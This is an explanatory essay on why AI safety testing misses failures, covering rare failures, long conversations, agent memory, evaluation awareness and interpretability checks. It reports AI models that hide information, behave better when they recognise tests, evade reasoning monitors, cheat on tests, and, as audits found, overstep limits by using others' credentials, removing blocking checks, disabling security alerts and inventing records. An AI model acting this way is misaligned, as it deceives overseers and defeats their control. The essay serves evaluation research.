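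Testing after every update doesn't help much here, because each new version starts from zero trials. If the invoice agent's operator runs 100 trials on each of the day's 144 versions and sees no failures, the 14,400 clean trials put an upper bound of about 1 in 4,800 on the day's average failure rate. But the version now paying invoices has passed only 100 of them, so its failure rate could be as high as 3%. The operator can count earlier versions' trials towards it only by assuming that the later rewrites did no damage, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

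OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives an example of a failure rate so low that a small test would usually miss it. Working with the evaluation group Apollo Research, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests designed to provoke covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, o3's rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. At 0.4%, a test of 100 trials would find no covert actions about two thirds of the time. OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained.

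An operator can find a rare failure in fewer trials by testing the situations where it is most likely. Say the invoice agent mishandles 1 request in 100,000, but only when a supplier changes its bank details, which happens in 1 request in 1,000. Within that group, the failure rate is 1 in 100. About 300 trials with changed bank details would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, while random requests would take about 300,000 trials to reach the same chance. But a person or program has to guess which situation to test.

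### Failures that need a history

A test suite that starts a new session for every case tests only how the system behaves at the start of a conversation. If customers can send 20 kinds of message, there are 20 possible first messages but 3.2 million possible sequences of five messages. Testing the same 20 first messages more often doesn't cover any of the longer sequences.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, recommends testing whole conversations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its reasoning that people obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Business Standard describes an example in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as help for a recently widowed relative seeking a financially secure partner. Each question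 may look harmless, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people.

Anthropic has one AI model play the user, as in Petri. A single inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation.

The difference between short and long tests can be large. *Protecting well being of users*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier results, gives these scores for three Claude models:

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations | Continuing older conversations |
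|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 look almost the same on single prompts. By the earlier formula for a known success rate, detecting a fall from 98.6% to 97.2% would take about 840 prompts, while detecting a fall from 86% to 56% would take fewer than 20 conversations. A long conversation costs more to run than a prompt, but an operator who avoids long tests to save money may spend more and get a weaker result.

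The way conversations are scored could explain part of the gap. If one bad reply fails a conversation, a model that handles each reply well 97.2% of the time would get through 20 replies without a mistake only 57% of the time, even if earlier messages had no effect on later ones. Users suffer whether the failures come from this accumulation or from the conversation history, but the remedies differ. An operator can distinguish the two causes by sending the message the model failed on to a fresh session several times. If the model handles it well there, the history probably caused the failure.

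Opus 4.5 scored 91% on older conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce this kind of failure once they measure it.

Memory needs similar treatment. The customer service agent studied by Shao and colleagues seemed safe for 60 rounds before its safety collapsed, and a test suite that starts with an empty memory each time would never reach that point. The operator should start some tests from copies of real memories, including the oldest and the most heavily used. But these copies can't show what the agent will learn from future customers.

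Some problems may appear only when a system works for as long as real tasks take. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi discusses an unreleased OpenAI model built for autonomous work. During internal use, the model got around restrictions to finish its tasks, and OpenAI took it offline to build new safeguards. Speaking for the company, Dean W. Ball wrote that new risks can emerge as AI systems work for longer. Internal trials are slow and expose the company's own systems to the model's faults, but they provide long, realistic histories.

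Agents can also pass their tests separately and fail together. Suppose the invoice agent pays a new account only if the purchasing agent also lists it, and the purchasing agent adds an account only if the invoice agent has it in memory. Both rules look cautious, and each agent passes its tests with a simulated partner that keeps an accurate list. But a false note in the invoice agent's memory can lead the purchasing agent to list the account, and the invoice agent can then treat that listing as independent confirmation of the note.

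OpenAI tests whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, but the false note would pass those tests because neither agent asks the other for anything unauthorised. The operator has to test the agents together, and a result for the group is no longer valid once any member changes. If ten agents each change once a day, the group changes ten times a day. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, called it "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, saying that results can vary for more reasons as testing moves from a model to a system to several agents.

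### Behaviour that changes under test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result is biased, and running more trials only makes the biased estimate more precise. Petri's developers tried to reduce this evaluation awareness.

Suppose an assistant breaks a rule in 2% of cases, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%. If an update raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. A gate would pass the update as a large improvement, although users still experience failures in 2% of cases.

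Measurements of evaluation awareness have risen since the first reports, but they come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recalls an early model that mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gives a figure of about 13% for that model, which was released in September 2025. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi in November 2026, quotes OpenAI's system card (the report published with a new model) as finding more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

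The percentages count only cases in which a model reveals its suspicion, so they are probably too low. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less dependable as evidence.

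Training meant to make a model safer can also make it more aware that it is being tested. The same speaker says that some of the alignment training in a joint project with OpenAI at least doubled this awareness in o3. OpenAI also warns that greater awareness may have affected the results of its training against covert actions, so part of the fall in those actions from 13% to 0.4% could be due to the model recognizing the test.

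Anthropic has tested how much a model's behavior depends on its awareness of being evaluated. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, internal patterns linked to concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained some of the improvement but not all of it.

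Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised when the task doesn't mention this. It found that metagaming increased during capabilities training. In a later study, models that frequently metagamed obeyed warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle might try to get past it. An operator therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to compare them.

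One response is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes replaying such conversations with a new model before its release. Signs that the model thought it was being tested were about as common in the replay as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, the replay predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of challenging prompts did in 4 of 4. These results are promising but come from very few cases. If the replay and the previous model's rate were equally good predictors, the replay would still do better in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time.

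Better scores can also become harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it somewhat reassuring that a model's frequent cheating was visible. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but on its own it would make any good result suspicious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue goals beyond those tasks.

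A practical rule is for an automated gate to record, with every result, any signs that the model is aware of being tested. If failures fall while those signs become more common, the gate should treat the improvement as inconclusive and test the update on cases drawn from real use.

### OpenAI's comparison of three methods

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains what each method contributes and where it falls short:

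| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether known failures have returned, and how versions compare on them | Failures outside the chosen cases, or whether the model would do the same in real use |
| Observation of training and real use | Unexpected failures during real tasks | Failures the monitors miss, or what the model would have done if a safeguard hadn't stopped it |
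| Adversarial audits | Rare or severe failures, and whether safeguards would contain them | How often those failures happen in real use |

*OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a РБК-Украина news report on the comparison, adds that audit results depend on the auditors' access and resources.

Observation revealed a failure that few people would have written a test for. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Audits have also found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When such a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms it and adds new tests.

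Real use provides far more cases than any test suite, but false alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If 10 of a day's 1,000,000 requests fail, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Users and tasks also change, which makes it hard to tell whether a new version is worse or is just being given harder tasks.

To compare versions fairly, OpenAI also has different models continue the same real conversations, with users' identities removed. For agents, a second model simulates tool replies using a snapshot of the files and the recorded tool calls. This avoids the earlier problem of recordings that no longer match when an updated agent works in a different order. But the model can detect the test from errors in the simulated replies, so OpenAI has to keep checking that the results predict behaviour in real use.

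The comparison is OpenAI's account of its own practice. It supports using all three methods, but it doesn't help an operator divide a budget among them because it gives no figures for how many failures each method finds or what each costs.

### Properties nobody thought to test

Running a test suite more often reduces the random error in the properties it measures, but gives no information about any others. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o had no case about flattery, so repeating them would not have shown whether the model flattered users.

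A test suite can also cover the right subject but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses to discuss suicide at all. It would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needs support and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends having subject experts help define a good answer and testing for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance.

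Open-ended search can find faults that nobody listed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met a goal for automated attacks on the filters that protect its models against misuse for biological weapons. The goal was to find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, had found combined. This is strong evidence that automated search can be productive, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. The search was open-ended only in its methods. It looked for new ways past a particular safeguard, and would not have detected that the model had become curt or started to flatter people.

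Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model is capable of but not an upper bound. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they know it can, but if they fail, a better method might still succeed. This argument doesn't depend on the models and methods available in 2024, which have changed a great deal since.

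Outside testers bring different ideas but need time to try them. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release instead of the agreed five. According to a standard that several evaluation groups follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days leaves little time to explore beyond the planned tests.

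Users are the largest and most varied group of testers, but they mostly report what annoys them. Someone should therefore also read a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about and, without using a checklist, write down anything odd.

The overlap between the faults found by two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many remain unfound. Suppose auditors find 12 kinds of fault in three months, users report 10, and 4 are on both lists. The users found a third of the auditors' faults. If they also found a third of all the faults, there are about 30 in total, of which 18 are known and 12 are not. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to find the same obvious faults, and it leaves out faults that neither group could notice.

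### Checking mechanisms instead of behaviour

All these methods examine what a system does. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez discusses checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour are still there. He compares ordinary testing to a driving test for a car that keeps modifying itself, and the proposed check to making sure the brakes are still connected to the wheels.

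The check would rely on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept such as "this request is harmful". A check of an assistant's refusals might work like this:

1. Find the features in the approved version that lead it to refuse.
2. Record how strongly they respond to a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests.
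3. After an update, run the same requests and compare the responses.
4. Suppress the features in the updated version. If it then stops refusing, they still control refusal.

Without the last step, a feature could keep responding to harmful requests after an update had cut its influence on the answer.

Barez gives three reasons to expect such checks to work where behavioural tests fall short. If 50 features produce refusal, a program can examine them without trying every possible harmful request. The check could take little enough compute to run on every batch of updates. It might also give an earlier warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably while the model still passed most of its tests.

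If that is right, the check would help with rare failures and perhaps with evaluation awareness. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the idea some support. Researchers found that features involved in recognising tests grew stronger during the original training, and that suppressing them changed the model's behaviour. But the work doesn't show that a program can track the features behind refusal through a series of small updates, or that those features weaken before the model starts refusing less often.

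Barez describes this as a research gap, saying that current methods map a fixed network and no mature method follows a structure while the network learns. An update might move the same function to a different pattern of activity, which would cause a false alarm. It might also leave the original feature intact but create another route to a harmful answer, which the check would miss. Nobody knows how much a feature can weaken before users are at risk, so an operator would have no basis for setting a threshold.

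The program would also have to measure the features with the agent's real memory, tools and instructions loaded. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, stored experience made agents less safe although their weights never changed, so inspecting the weights alone would not have revealed the problem. A customer who rents a model through an API usually can't see its internal activity. And if nobody has thought of flattery as a problem, the program won't measure the features behind it.

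Developers are starting to try related methods. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

A direct test of Barez's idea would weaken a model's safety training in many small steps, as a series of bad updates might, and measure the model's features and refusals after each step. Measuring the features on every update would be worthwhile if changes in them reliably triggered a warning several steps before refusals declined, and triggered none during a similar series of harmless updates.
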